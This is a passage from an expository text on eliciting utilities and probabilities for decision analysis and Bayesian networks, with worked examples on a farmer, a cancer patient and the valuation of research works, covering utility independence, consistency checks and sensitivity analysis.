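This method requires each attribute to be utility independent of the others, which means that a person's answers to gambles over its levels don't depend on the levels of the other attributes. The facilitator can test this by asking the same standard gamble about income twice, once with heavy work and once with light. If the farmer answers 0.6 the first time and 0.4 the second, the interpolation is wrong. Gonzales and Perny give an example of preferences that no multilinear function can represent. With white wine, a diner finds vegetables as good as lamb and both better than beef, but with red wine, vegetables fall between lamb and beef. The function would have to put vegetables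 at the top of the scale with white wine but only partway up with red.

Utility functions can also have intermediate nodes. Just as soil and rainfall can feed into "growing conditions", income and workload can feed into a single score for "living standard", which then combines with soil health. This cuts the 25 numbers to 11, but it only works if a person's answers about gambles over income and workload together are the same whatever the soil. The answers of the farmer in the first table would not meet this condition. With worse soil, high income and heavy work is 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43 of the way from the worst living standard to the best, but with better soil it is (0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.38 of the way.

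| Method for a CPT | Counterpart for utilities | Free numbers on the farm | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterBeta with parent weights | additive function | 5 | no attribute affects another's value |
| Functional interpolation | multilinear function | 9 | each middle level stays equally far up its scale |
| Intermediate node | one score for a group | 11 | the other attributes do not affect gambles within the group |

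Noisy-OR is closer to the multiplicative utility functions, which rest on a different independence condition.

Interaction between attributes causes the same problem for the additive function as for InterBeta. Suppose the facilitator starts from the worst outcome and improves each attribute alone, keeping the others at their worst. Utility rises by 0.3 for income, 0.2 for workload and 0.2 for soil health, which total 0.7. If the facilitator instead starts from the best outcome and worsens each attribute alone, utility falls by 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, which total 1.3. Under additive independence, both totals would be 1. A facilitator who routinely rescales the weights to sum to 1 would not notice the discrepancy.

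The error can change the recommendation. Dividing the first set of weights by 0.7 gives income a weight of about 0.43, so high income with heavy work and worse soil gets a utility of 0.43 instead of 0.30. Suppose the alternative is a gamble with a 35% chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, which has an expected utility of 0.35. The additive function gives the certain outcome a higher utility than the gamble, although the farmer's own utilities favour the gamble. Different weights cannot fix this, because high income raises utility by 0.3 when work is heavy and by 0.5 when it is light, and a single weight cannot match both. As with a CPT, the facilitator has to ask about combinations of the attributes that interact, and can save questions only on the others.

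## Whether utilities can be treated as if they were probabilities

A Bayesian network lets the facilitator ask about one variable at a time because probabilities multiply. If many pests occur in 10% of seasons, and the yield is low in 60% of those seasons, then by the chain rule many pests and a low yield occur together in 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% of seasons. If 20% of all seasons have a low yield, then by Bayes' rule many pests occur in 0.06 / 0.20 = 30% of low-yield seasons. The agronomist can therefore start from whichever variable is easier.

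Utilities do not generally obey the rules of probability. A generalized additive independence (GAI) model adds terms that can share variables, and no term has a fixed meaning by itself. Several researchers have therefore looked for a kind of utility that behaves like a probability, so that a facilitator could ask about preferences in the same order as the probabilities in a Bayesian network.

### Utility distributions

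Shoham (1997) made the most literal proposal in *A Symmetric View of Utilities and Probabilities*. A utility distribution divides a person's satisfaction among "factors", just as a probability distribution divides certainty among possible states. Each factor is either present or absent, and the factors' shares sum to one. An outcome's utility is the total share of the factors present in it.

The farmer's utilities for the eight extreme outcomes, in which each attribute is at its best or worst level, fit this pattern with five factors:

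| Factor | Share |
|---|---|
| high income | 0.3 |
| light work | 0.2 |
| better soil | 0.2 |
| high income and light work together | 0.2 |
| light work and better soil together | 0.1 |

High income with light work and worse soil contains the first, second and fourth factors, so its utility is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7, as before.

*Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* (Shoham, 2013), a second paper from 1997 that was later put online, points out that any utility function can be reproduced by some set of factors. However, this may take almost as many factors as there are outcomes, which would save nothing. The factors can also be strange. In *CUI Networks*, Engel and Wellman (2008) mention a person for whom wealth alone is worth 3, health alone 2, and both together only 4. A share cannot be negative, so the analyst cannot subtract 1 for the overlap. One solution is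 a factor worth 1 for "being healthy or wealthy or both", plus 1 for health and 2 for wealth.

Shoham also separates two meanings of "given". A meal planner might want John's utility for beef given that the starter is salmon mousse, or given that John is a vegetarian. The first condition is a fact about the meal, and the second is a fact about John's tastes. Decision theorists normally mean the first, but Shoham's conditional utility is the second. Suppose someone's satisfaction comes entirely from three cars, with shares of 0.7 for a Ford, 0.2 for a Maserati and 0.1 for a Rolls-Royce. If this person turns out to take no pleasure in British cars, the Ford's share becomes

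0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2) ≈ 0.78.

The arithmetic is the same as for a conditional probability, so a utility network can use the same calculations as a Bayesian network. Its arrows represent purposes instead of causes. An arrow from "love of art" to "visiting the museum" means the person values the visit because it serves the love of art.

The questions would be odd, though. To learn the conditional share of income, the facilitator would have to ask how much of the farmer's satisfaction would come from income if the farmer cared nothing for soil. The farmer has never been indifferent to soil and so has no experience to draw on, whereas an agronomist asked to imagine a season with many pests can remember one. Shoham says there is too little experience to judge whether people will find factors intuitive.

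### Ratios of utilities

La Mura and Shoham (2013), in *Expected Utility Networks*, a 1999 paper later put online, define independence by multiplication. They choose a reference outcome and compare utilities by their ratios. Two attributes are independent if improving one multiplies utility by the same number whatever the level of the other. They give two versions of the health and wealth example:

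| | Neither | Wealth only | Health only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Second person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Wealth doubles the first person's utility with or without health, so the attributes are independent in this sense. Wealth also doubles the second person's utility without health, but raises it by only a third with health, so that person's utilities are additive.

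An expected utility network is a graph with one kind of line for probabilistic dependence and another for dependence between utilities. Suppose the two kinds of line connect two groups of variables only through a third group. Once the third group is settled, different people can make the decisions in the first two without consulting each other, and together do as well as a single decision maker.

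But a utility's zero point is arbitrary, and ratios depend on it. Adding 1 to each of the first person's utilities gives 2, 3, 4 and 7. The ranking of gambles stays the same, but wealth now multiplies utility by 1.5 without health and by 1.75 with it, so the two are no longer independent. Subtracting 1 instead gives 0, 1, 2 and 5, the utilities that Bacchus and Grove used to illustrate dependence. For any two yes-or-no attributes that reinforce each other, some choice of zero makes them independent, so we learn nothing about the person from that independence unless something else fixes the zero.

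With more attributes, the condition is restrictive because the same zero has to work in every case. On the farm, adding 0.3 to every utility makes income and workload independent when the soil is worse, but the analyst has to add 0.25 when the soil is better. No constant works for income and soil health, whose values add up at a given workload. The network would therefore connect all three attributes and save no questions, whereas the GAI model reduced the farmer's 25 numbers to 13.

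La Mura and Shoham fix the scale by setting the expected utility of everything that might happen at 1 and choosing the utility of one other event. That second choice still moves the zero. The first also ties the utilities to the probabilities. If many pests have a probability of 0.1 and a utility of 0.1, and few pests have a utility of 1.1, the average is

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 1.

If the probability of many pests rises to 0.2, the average falls to 0.9 and the analyst has to rescale. For events like these, whose utilities are averages over outcomes, La Mura and Shoham find that Bayes' rule holds only in a hybrid version that includes probabilities. They avoid asking people for such averages by eliciting only ratios between complete outcomes.

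They call these ratios natural to elicit because people only have to compare orders of magnitude. But "twice as good" has no meaning until the respondent knows what counts as zero. A gamble could define it: one outcome is twice as good as another if an even chance of getting the first or an outcome with utility 0 is as good as getting the second for certain. In the first person's table, however, even having neither health nor wealth has a utility of 1, so the respondent would have to imagine an outcome just enough worse to have a utility of 0.

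### Attribute dominance utility

In *Attribute Dominance Utility*, Abbas and Howard (2005) keep ordinary utilities but consider only people for whom an outcome is as bad as the worst one if any attribute is at its minimum. For example, if death is the minimum for health, no amount of money makes up for it.

This condition gives the ratios a meaning. Let x be wealth and y be health, and set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. The marginal utility of wealth, U(x), is the utility of having x with the best health. The conditional utility of health given wealth is

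U(y | x) = U(x, y) / U(x).

The worst health makes the utility 0 at any level of wealth, so this ratio is simply the answer to a standard gamble for health y, with wealth fixed at x throughout. That answer does not depend on the analyst's choice of zero or unit. Rearranging the equation gives a chain rule:

U(x, y) = U(x) × U(y | x).

Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, illustrates the rule with a cancer patient who is choosing between chemotherapy and radiotherapy. Wealth here means consumption, from 0 to 1 in millions of dollars, and health means quality of life, also from 0 to 1. In perfect health, the patient values gambles over money by their average payout, so U(x) = x. The conditional utility of health is

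U(y | x) = (1 − e^(−y/(0.3 + x))) / (1 − e^(−1/(0.3 + x))).

At x = y = 0.5, the calculation is:

- U(x) = 0.5
- U(y | x) = (1 − e^(−0.625)) / (1 − e^(−1.25)) ≈ 0.465 / 0.713 ≈ 0.65
- U(x, y) ≈ 0.5 × 0.65 ≈ 0.33

The conditional utility of quality of life depends on wealth. A quality of life of 0.5 has a conditional utility of about 0.78 for a patient with $100,000 but 0.59 for one with $1 million, so the poorer patient is more cautious about health.

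### Reversing an arrow

A utility diagram represents these preferences with a node for each attribute. An arrow from wealth to health means that the conditional utility of health may depend on wealth. As in a Bayesian network, the arrow also sets the order of the questions, and reversing it changes what the facilitator asks:

| Arrow | First question | Answer | Second question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
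| wealth to health | In perfect health, what chance of $1 million, against nothing, is as good as $500,000? | 0.50 | With $500,000, what chance of perfect health, against the worst, is as good as a quality of life of 0.5? | 0.65 |
| health to wealth | With $1 million, what chance of perfect health, against the worst, is as good as a quality of life of 0.5? | 0.59 | With a quality of life of 0.5, what chance of $1 million, against nothing, is as good as $500,000? | 0.55 |

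Either pair of answers multiplies to about 0.33. The facilitator can also calculate the last answer from the others with the counterpart of Bayes' rule:

U(x | y) = U(y | x) × U(x) / U(y) ≈ 0.65 × 0.50 / 0.59 ≈ 0.55.

The patient who was neutral about financial risk in perfect health is therefore slightly averse to it in poorer health. If the patient had answered 0.50 instead of 0.55, the second pair would give about 0.30, and at least one of the four answers would need to be rechecked. Bielza and colleagues note that the facilitator can also choose the order that the respondent finds more comfortable.

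In larger diagrams, the analyst can reverse an arrow only when its two nodes have the same other parents. The analyst can add arrows to make the parents match, as long as this creates no cycle, but each extra arrow adds conditions to the questions. Removing an arrow requires evidence of independence. Abbas used his own model of how attributes might depend on each other to estimate that wrongly assuming independence could lead to the wrong decision about 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

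A respondent who meets the condition has to give far fewer numbers. With three attributes at three levels, the chain rule requires one number for the first attribute, two for the second and four for the third, for a total of 7 instead of 25.

### What the condition excludes

The farmer's utilities do not meet this condition. Low income with light work and better soil has a utility of 0.5, but the condition would make it 0. Of the eight extreme outcomes, only the best would have a utility above 0. The condition also rules out every additive function in which two or more attributes matter, because a good level of one attribute still adds utility when another is at its worst.

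The analyst might lower the minimums until the condition holds, for instance by defining the lowest income as losing the farm and the heaviest workload as one that kills the farmer. But then the gambles would involve disasters, and the outcomes the farmer actually faces might cluster near the top of the scale. The condition can fail even in medicine, since a patient with children may well prefer dying with $1 million to dying with nothing.

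The mathematical match with probability is also only partial. Attribute dominance utilities resemble cumulative probabilities, such as the chance that rainfall and temperature are both at or below given levels. A row of conditional utilities therefore rises from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, whereas the entries in a CPT row are separate probabilities that sum to 1.

Cumulative probabilities must also satisfy a requirement that utilities need not. Suppose two attributes each have a worst, a middle and a best level, and the utilities are:

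- both at their best: 1
- one at its best and the other in the middle: 0.8
- both in the middle: 0.5
- either at its worst: 0

If these were cumulative probabilities, the chance that both quantities were at their top level would be

1 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.1,

which is impossible. As utilities, the numbers are perfectly reasonable. Raising one attribute from the middle to the best adds 0.3 when the other is in the middle, but only 0.2 when the other is already at its best. The chain rule still works too, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Abbas (2014), in *Background and Research Overview*, requires only that the utilities are 0 when any attribute is at its minimum, lie between 0 and 1, and never fall as an attribute improves. An analyst can therefore borrow the chain rule and Bayes' rule safely, but a technique that relies on every property of a probability distribution could exclude some reasonable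 preferences.

### Without dominance

Abbas also gives a formula that needs no dominance condition. If U(x | y) now means how far x lies up the scale from the worst wealth to the best at a given y, then

U(x, y) = U(best x, y) × U(x | y) + U(worst x, y) × (1 − U(x | y)).

The multilinear function interpolates in the same way, but a level's position on the scale may depend on the other attributes. If dominance held, the second term would be zero, leaving a simple product. Without dominance, expanding around each further attribute doubles the number of terms, so three attributes can need eight. The respondent may also have to judge one attribute at many combinations of the others, and Abbas accepts that this may be hard.

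Reversing arrows becomes unreliable as well. Probabilistic independence always runs in both directions, but utility independence may not. Engel and Wellman give these utilities for a very fit person:

| | Rich | Medium income | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Countryside | 10 | 6 | 4 |

In both the city and the countryside, the utility of a medium income is a third of the way from that of being poor to that of being rich. The person therefore makes the same choices between gambles on wealth wherever they live, so wealth is utility independent of location. But the person prefers the city when rich and the countryside when poor, so location is not utility independent of wealth. Abbas represents such cases with diagrams in which arrows can point either way or both ways.

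Using differences instead of ratios avoids the problems with the zero point. Brafman and Engel define conditional utility so that it obeys chain and Bayes' rules with addition in place of multiplication. In the health and wealth example with utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 5, gaining health first adds 2 and wealth then adds 3, while gaining wealth first adds 1 and health then adds 4. Both orders total 5, and adding a constant to every utility changes none of the steps. *Decomposed Utility Functions and Graphical Models for Reasoning About Preferences* reports that independence defined this way has the same formal properties as probabilistic independence. This seems the soundest version of the analogy because it does not require people to find all outcomes with one bad attribute equally terrible. A facilitator still has to measure every step in the same unit, just as the terms of a GAI model need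 a common scale.

### Whether the questions are easier

None of these proposals seems to have been tried with real respondents in published work. La Mura and Shoham assume the preferences of the auction bidder in their main example, and Abbas's cancer patient is invented. Leonelli and Smith (2016), in *Directed expected utility networks*, come closest. They reject La Mura and Shoham's conditional utility as "non-standard" and combine probabilities with the usual kind of utility independence in one graph. Their example, on free school meals in the UK, grew out of meetings with local authorities about food poverty. Those discussions suggested that an additive utility function was far from ideal, partly because the value of educational attainment sometimes seemed to depend on health. However, Leonelli and Smith assumed the shapes of the utility curves instead of eliciting them.

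The claim that these questions are easier therefore rests on argument. *Attribute Dominance Utility* presents its conditional utilities as easier to elicit, and Bielza and colleagues add that these utilities spare people explicit trade-offs between attributes, which can be painful in decisions about life and death. Each of the patient's four questions did vary only health or only money. But all four were standard gambles with a certain option, which tend to exaggerate caution, and two carried a risk of the worst possible health. Errors also multiply. If the patient answers 0.60 instead of 0.50 to the first question about money, the utility of $500,000 rises by a fifth at every level of health.

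The model still implies trade-offs between money and health. The patient's utilities imply that $500,000 with perfect health is as good as $1 million with a quality of life of about 0.41, since both have a utility of 0.5. The patient never stated this directly; it follows from the gamble answers and the assumption that the worst health and the lowest consumption are equally bad. A facilitator should show the patient a few of these implied trade-offs before relying on the model.

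In a short first trial, the facilitator could ask a patient the four questions in the table, then ask directly what chance of $1 million with perfect health, with the worst outcome otherwise, is as good as $500,000 with a quality of life of 0.5. The direct answer should match both products. To test the dominance condition, the facilitator could ask whether the patient would rather die with $1 million or with nothing.

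## Checking the answers and deciding which to revise

The main way to check answers that can't be compared with the facts is to ask for the same number by two methods, as in the proposed trial with the cancer patient. Renooij lists three properties to verify in an expert's probabilities: calibration (they match observed frequencies), coherence, and reliability (the expert would give the same answers again). Utilities have no observed frequencies to match, so a facilitator can check only their coherence and reliability.

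### Checking probabilities

The simplest check is that each row of a CPT sums to one. Suppose the agronomist gives low, medium and high yields probabilities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.35, which sum to 1.20. Dividing each by 1.20 gives 0.33, 0.38 and 0.29, but this assumes that all three were too high in the same proportion. If the agronomist had said a low yield was "at least 40% likely", it would be better to keep the 0.40 and reduce the other two to 0.34 and 0.26. This is easiest to sort out during the interview, while the agronomist still remembers the reasons for each number.

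The facilitator can also ask for the probability of the complement. Someone who gives a 0.70 chance that the yield will be high and later a 0.40 chance that it will not be high has overestimated at least one of the two. Renooij recommends preparing both questions in advance to limit overestimation and overconfidence.

These checks go only so far, because any network whose rows all sum to one is coherent. Its tables define exactly one joint distribution, however unrealistic. To expose a contradiction, the facilitator has to ask for a number that the network can already calculate. Suppose the agronomist says that many pests occur in 10% of seasons, and that the chance of a high yield is 0.20 with many pests and 0.70 with few. The network then gives an overall chance of

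0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.65.

If the agronomist thinks that only half of all seasons bring a high yield, at least one of the four figures needs to change.

Repeating questions tests reliability, but Renooij considers it infeasible to ask for every probability in a network twice. It is quicker to show the expert the distributions for different combinations of the parents side by side. The agronomist might see that many pests cut the chance of a high yield from 0.70 to 0.20 and say whether the drop looks right. Renooij reports that when an expert working with Ward Edwards kept such relationships in mind while answering, the probabilities had high test-retest reliability.

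A facilitator can repeat a few questions after a week or two. If the agronomist has learned nothing new, a changed probability shows how rough the first one was. A changed utility is harder to interpret. If $50,000 has a utility of 0.70 for the farmer in March and 0.60 in April, one answer may have been careless, or the farmer may have come to see money differently. Either way, the facilitator can test utilities from 0.60 to 0.70 to see whether the decision changes.

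### Ratio comparisons

Because utilities have no rows to add up, the facilitator can check them with a chain of ratios, as with the patient who compared losing one eye, total blindness and death. The ratios along the chain should multiply to the ratio the person gives when comparing the first and last outcomes directly. Ratios of utilities need a zero point, such as normal health for an illness, or a world in which nobody did the work for a piece of research. On the farm, the facilitator can ask the farmer to compare improvements instead, since the ratio of two differences in utility does not depend on the zero. Starting from the worst outcome, high income adds 0.3 to the farmer's utility, light work 0.2 and better soil 0.2. The farmer should therefore say that the extra income is worth 1.5 times as much as the lighter work, that the lighter work is worth the same as the better soil, and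 that the extra income is worth 1.5 times as much as the better soil.

Nuño Sempere built a web tool for such comparisons and described it in *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions*. The user says how many times as valuable one item is as another, and a sorting procedure chooses the pairs so that the user can never rank three items in a circle. The ratios can still conflict. In Sempere's example, one document was worth about 50 times as much as a second, and a third was worth 100 times as much as the first. The third should therefore have been worth about 5,000 times as much as the second, but the direct answer was about 1,000. An earlier session with the same documents had produced fairly different ratios.

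Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, then tried the tool on six researchers from effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Each spent one to two hours comparing 15 works, which ranged from an internet forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Sempere had hoped to use their combined answers as a unit of research value.

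The researchers ranked the works fairly similarly but disagreed widely about the ratios between their values. Fin Moorhouse valued the most valuable work about 130,000 times as much as the least valuable (5.1 orders of magnitude), while Gavin Leech's ratio was about 4 trillion (12.6 orders of magnitude). The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

Individual researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin valued work M at twice work L, L at 100 times K, and K at twice J. This implies that M is worth 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as much as J, but Yagudin's direct answer was 33. Leech tried hard to be consistent, but two chains of comparisons between another pair of works implied ratios of 10 and 50,000.

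### Reconciling a chain

An analyst can find a consistent set of values that stays as close as possible to the answers. Logarithms turn the products into sums, so the analyst looks for the values that minimise the total squared error in the logarithms. On a base-10 scale, Yagudin's chain adds up to

0.30 + 2.00 + 0.30 = 2.60,

while the direct answer is 1.52. Least squares divides the gap of 1.08 equally among the four answers, so each moves by 0.27. This means dividing each link in the chain by about 1.87 and multiplying the direct answer by the same number:

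| Comparison | Yagudin's answer | Reconciled ratio |
|---|---|---|
| M to L | 2 | 1.07 |
| L to K | 100 | 53.6 |
| K to J | 2 | 1.07 |
| M to J | 33 | 61.6 |

M is now worth about 62 times as much as J by either route. Sempere's method instead takes the geometric mean of the two routes, which here would give √(400 × 33) ≈ 115. The least-squares figure is closer to the direct answer because the chain contains three errors and the direct answer contains only one.

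The reconciled figures are more consistent than the answers they are based on. If Yagudin's only mistake was the 100, and the right figure was about 8, then M is worth 33 times as much as J and the smoothing has changed three correct answers. If the only mistake was the 33, the right ratio is 400. We can't tell from the arithmetic which answer is wrong, so only Yagudin can say which to change. The smoothing has also nearly removed a clear preference for M over L, since M was worth twice as much as L and is now worth only 7% more.

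Smoothing also can't correct a distortion that affects every answer in the same way. Suppose someone always reports the square root of the true ratio. They would report ratios of 4, 9 and 36 as 2, 3 and 6, and these answers pass the check perfectly because 2 × 3 = 6. But they could still lead to a bad decision. A 40% chance of something four times as valuable as a sure option is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 times as much as that option, but with the reported ratio of 2 it appears to be worth only 0.8 times as much.

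The researchers may also have been answering different questions. Some were unsure whether "value" meant everything a work had achieved or only what would not have happened without it. On the second reading, the value of Shannon's paper depends on how soon someone else would have invented information theory. That is a question of fact, so in an influence diagram it would belong in a chance node, with a probability from an expert. Some of the disagreement about value was therefore probably about what would have happened without each work.

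### A statistical measure of inconsistency

Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, applied the least-squares idea to each researcher's full set of answers. The model is

log(answer) = log(value of first work) − log(value of second work) + σ × random error,

with the value of one work fixed at 1. The comparisons only need to link all the works together, so 14 well-chosen answers are enough for 15 works. Any further answers make it possible to estimate σ, which measures the respondent's inconsistency.

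For five of the researchers, σ was between 0.86 and 1.04 in natural logarithms. A σ of 0.87 means that a typical answer is too high or too low by a factor of about 2.4. Leech's σ was 2.22, a factor of about 9, but it fell to 0.87 when Moss removed four extreme answers. This explains how Sempere could call Leech generally consistent. Moss recommends regression methods that give outliers less influence. It would also make sense to show Leech the four answers and ask what happened.

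The values remained very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Leech's valuation of Shannon's paper ran from about 135 to 150,000 times the value of the reference work. Moss suspects that the model's estimate of the uncertainty is wrong, partly because the model assumes that all comparisons are equally difficult. Comparing two similar forum posts is presumably easier than comparing a forum post with Shannon's paper.

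### Showing people their inconsistencies

In both Yagudin's answers and Sempere's example, the direct ratio was smaller than the chain implied. *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility* (Baron, Wu and colleagues, 2001) found the same pattern among 20 people, most of them students. When they compared conditions by ratios, they rated blindness in one eye as 0.138 times as bad as total blindness, on average, and total blindness as 0.174 times as bad as being both blind and deaf. Multiplying these implies that blindness in one eye is 0.024 times as bad as being both blind and deaf. When people compared those two conditions directly, the average was 0.106, over four times as much, which means they saw a smaller difference between the conditions than the chain implied.

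Baron and colleagues think the inconsistency is more likely to come from people anchoring on one condition when they judge the next than from a concern for fairness. Fairness could have affected the answers when participants judged how many people cured of one condition would do as much good as 10 people cured of another, because they might have wanted to give all patients a similar chance of treatment. But the inconsistency was just as strong when the question mentioned only how bad the conditions were.

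The experiment also tested whether participants' ratings matched their judgements of differences. Nineteen of the 20 participants said that going from blind to both blind and deaf was worse than going from healthy to blind. That implies a rating for blindness below 50 on a scale from 0 (healthy) to 100 (blind and deaf). Nineteen of them rated it 50 or higher, although the instructions told them to make the scale match their judgements of differences.

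In a second experiment by Baron and colleagues, an interviewer showed 22 people where their answers conflicted and explained that an insurer would not know which figure to use. The interviewer then asked whether they could make the numbers consistent while still expressing their true opinions. Almost everyone found this acceptable, though not everyone managed it. On a logarithmic scale where 0 means perfect consistency, inconsistency fell from 0.29 to 0.07 for ratings on a line and from 1.06 to 0.46 for the questions about curing people. The average gap between the two methods narrowed from 0.187 to 0.151 on a scale from 0 to 1.

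The smaller gap suggests that people were getting closer to a single underlying scale, but the ratio check does not seem to have caused it. The improvement was linked to people lowering their overly high ratings on the line, which the check on differences probably prompted. Using both checks therefore seems wise.

People might also become more consistent through practice. A third experiment tested this with 60 students, a third of whom received no check. The others checked either their ratings on a line or their ratios, and then judged a new set of conditions, such as paralysis instead of blindness and deafness. Inconsistency fell in the two groups that had done a check but not in the control group. For the two groups combined, the benefit extended to the method they had not checked, but it was smaller. A farmer who has resolved a few conflicts about income and workload may therefore give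 more consistent answers about soil without further help.

Moss advises respondents not to try to be consistent at all. Someone who calculates each answer from the previous ones adds no new information, and the result depends on the order of the questions. This advice fits Baron's results if the facilitator separates answering from revising. The farmer first answers each question afresh, so that the conflicts show how uncertain the answers are. The facilitator then shows the farmer the largest conflicts and asks which answers to change.

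### Finding the probabilities that matter

A doubtful answer is not always worth correcting. *Sensitivity analysis* (Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema, 2000) illustrates this with a small invented network about a cancer patient. Cancer that has spread can cause a brain tumour and raise blood calcium, and either of these can lead to a coma. A brain tumour also makes severe headaches more likely. Each of the network's 11 free probabilities has a first estimate and a plausible interval, the range that probably contains the true value.

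In a one-way sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies one probability and keeps the others fixed. With the first estimates, the chance of a coma within three years is 0.32. Varying three of the probabilities changes it as follows:

| Probability varied | First estimate | Chance of coma as it goes from 0 to 1 | Plausible interval | Chance of coma over that interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brain tumour, if the cancer has spread | 0.20 | 0.31 to 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.50 | 0.316 to 0.329 |
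| raised calcium, if the cancer has spread | 0.80 | 0.22 to 0.34 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.314 to 0.326 |
| raised calcium, if it has not spread | 0.20 | 0.21 to 0.78 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.29 to 0.38 |

The last probability deserves the most attention. Of the other two, the chance of raised calcium has more influence when varied over its full range, but the expert is already fairly sure of it. The chance of a brain tumour is so uncertain that it has slightly more effect when varied within its plausible interval. The facilitator therefore has to consider both influence and uncertainty. *Involving Uncertainty in Bayesian Network Tuning* (2025) supports this in a related task, adjusting a network's probabilities until it gives a required answer. Two methods that accounted for each probability's uncertainty consistently did better than methods that used its influence alone.

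All the changes in the table follow straight lines. The probability of any full combination of states is a product with one entry from each table, so the varied entry appears in it at most once. An overall probability such as the chance of a coma is a sum of these products. Once the doctor has observed something, however, the result is a ratio of two such sums. Let t be the chance of severe headaches without a brain tumour. The chance that a patient with severe headaches has a tumour is

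0.064 / (0.064 + 0.92t),

which is 0.10 at the first estimate of t = 0.60 but 0.41 at t = 0.10. In general, the one-parameter sensitivity function has the form

(a × t + b) / (c × t + d).

Three calculations at different values of t normally determine the whole curve. In tables with more than two states, the rest of the row has to change as well. If the agronomist's 0.70 for high yield rises to 0.80, the 0.05 and 0.25 for low and medium yields usually shrink in proportion, to 0.03 and 0.17.

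The graph also shows which probabilities cannot affect a given result. Headaches do not affect comas in this network, so the two headache probabilities are irrelevant to the chance of a coma unless the doctor has observed whether the patient has headaches. In *Practicable Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Belief Networks*, Coupé and van der Gaag use the graph's independence structure to exclude such irrelevant probabilities, which makes the analysis fast enough for practical use.

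Varying one probability at a time can miss joint effects. If calcium is usually raised when the cancer has spread, most of these patients already have a high risk of coma, and a brain tumour adds little to it. Varying the chance of a tumour from 0 to 1 then changes the chance of a coma by only 0.03. If cancer that had spread never raised calcium, the same variation would change the chance of a coma by 0.15. Analysts can detect this interaction with a two-way analysis, which varies both probabilities together. They can vary more than two at once, but the results are hard to interpret.

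### Stepwise refinement

Coupé and colleagues turn sensitivity analysis into a procedure for elicitation:

1. The expert gives quick answers for the whole network, with a plausible interval for each.
2. The analyst varies the probabilities within their intervals, singly and in pairs, and finds those with the largest effects.
3. The facilitator looks for those that could still be improved, for example by a slower type of question, more experts, a search of the literature or new data.
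4. The facilitator decides which improvements are worth their cost, obtains the new answers, and returns to step 2.

The analyst has to repeat the analysis after each round of revisions because changing one probability can make another more important. The work ends when the network performs well enough, when better answers aren't worth the effort, or when nobody has more knowledge to add.

The procedure depends on the intervals being wide enough. An overconfident agronomist who is sure that a probability lies between 0.68 and 0.72 would remove it from the list of candidates for revision, even though it might really be 0.50. Coupé and colleagues therefore recommend pessimistic intervals. They also admit that simply asking for a lower and an upper bound leaves it unclear whether the range has a 90%, 95% or 100% chance of containing the true value.

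*Sensitivity Analysis of Decision-Theoretic Networks* (Coupé, 2000) reports a test on a network about infants with a hole between the heart's lower chambers. The network had 38 variables and 1,298 probabilities. Fixed rules and impossible combinations determined 560 of the probabilities, and the other 738 had to be estimated. The researchers obtained three complete sets of probabilities from sources with different levels of knowledge, the best informed of which was a specialist. In each of the other two sets, they replaced the most influential probabilities with the specialist's. A limited number of replacements brought the network's predictions close to those it made with the specialist's full set.

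This is good evidence that the procedure can save a specialist's time. It does not show that the predictions were accurate, because they were compared with the specialist's own network rather than with what happened to patients. The team that built the oesophageal cancer network was also using the procedure, but Coupé describes practical experience with it at that point as limited.

For a decision, a change in a probability matters only if it changes the best choice. Suppose a doctor would order a scan if the chance of a brain tumour, given severe headaches, were above 20%. If the probability of headaches without a tumour varies across its plausible interval, that chance stays between 9% and 13%, so a better estimate would not affect the decision. If the probability of a tumour when the cancer has not spread varies across its interval, the chance ranges from 5% to 30%, so this probability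 is the one to ask about again because its value could change the decision.

### The utility at which the choice changes

The same reasoning can spare the farmer most of the questions about utilities. Suppose the farmer can sign a contract whose outcome has a utility of 0.85, or sell on the open market. The market gives an 80% chance of the best outcome, with utility 1, and otherwise a poor season whose utility, v, the facilitator does not know. The market is the better choice if

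0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × v > 0.85,

which means that v must be above 0.25. It makes no difference whether v is 0.4 or 0.9.

The facilitator can therefore replace a full standard gamble with one question, which is whether the farmer would rather have the poor season for certain or a 25% chance of the best outcome and a 75% chance of the worst. If the farmer prefers the poor season, v is above 0.25 and the market is the better choice. If the farmer prefers the gamble, the contract is better. A farmer whose indifference point is far from 25% should find the question easy to answer. One who hesitates is probably close to the threshold, where the market and the contract are almost equally good anyway.

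The threshold depends on the other numbers. If the contract's utility were 0.90 instead of 0.85, v would have to be above 0.5. If the chance of the best outcome were 75% instead of 80%, v would have to be above 0.4. The facilitator should calculate the threshold for the plausible values of these numbers before relying on a single comparison. If v is above 0.5, the market is the better choice in both of these cases too.

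Expected utility changes linearly with the utility of any one outcome, and the slope is that outcome's probability. If the poor season had a 2% chance instead of 20%, changing v from 0 to 1 would alter the market's expected utility by only 0.02. The agronomist's probabilities show which of the farmer's utilities to ask about most carefully, so it makes sense to elicit at least rough probabilities first.

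### Choosing questions by their expected value

When many utilities are unknown, a computer can choose the next question by its expected value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to improve the decision. Calculating this requires a probability distribution over the respondent's utilities. Suppose v is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Its average is 0.5, so the market has an expected utility of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90 and is the better choice for now.

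The facilitator could ask whether v is above 0.25:

- A "yes" has a probability of 0.75. The average of v rises to 0.625, and the market is worth 0.925.
- A "no" has a probability of 0.25. The average of v falls to 0.125, the market is worth only 0.825, and the farmer switches to the contract, worth 0.85.

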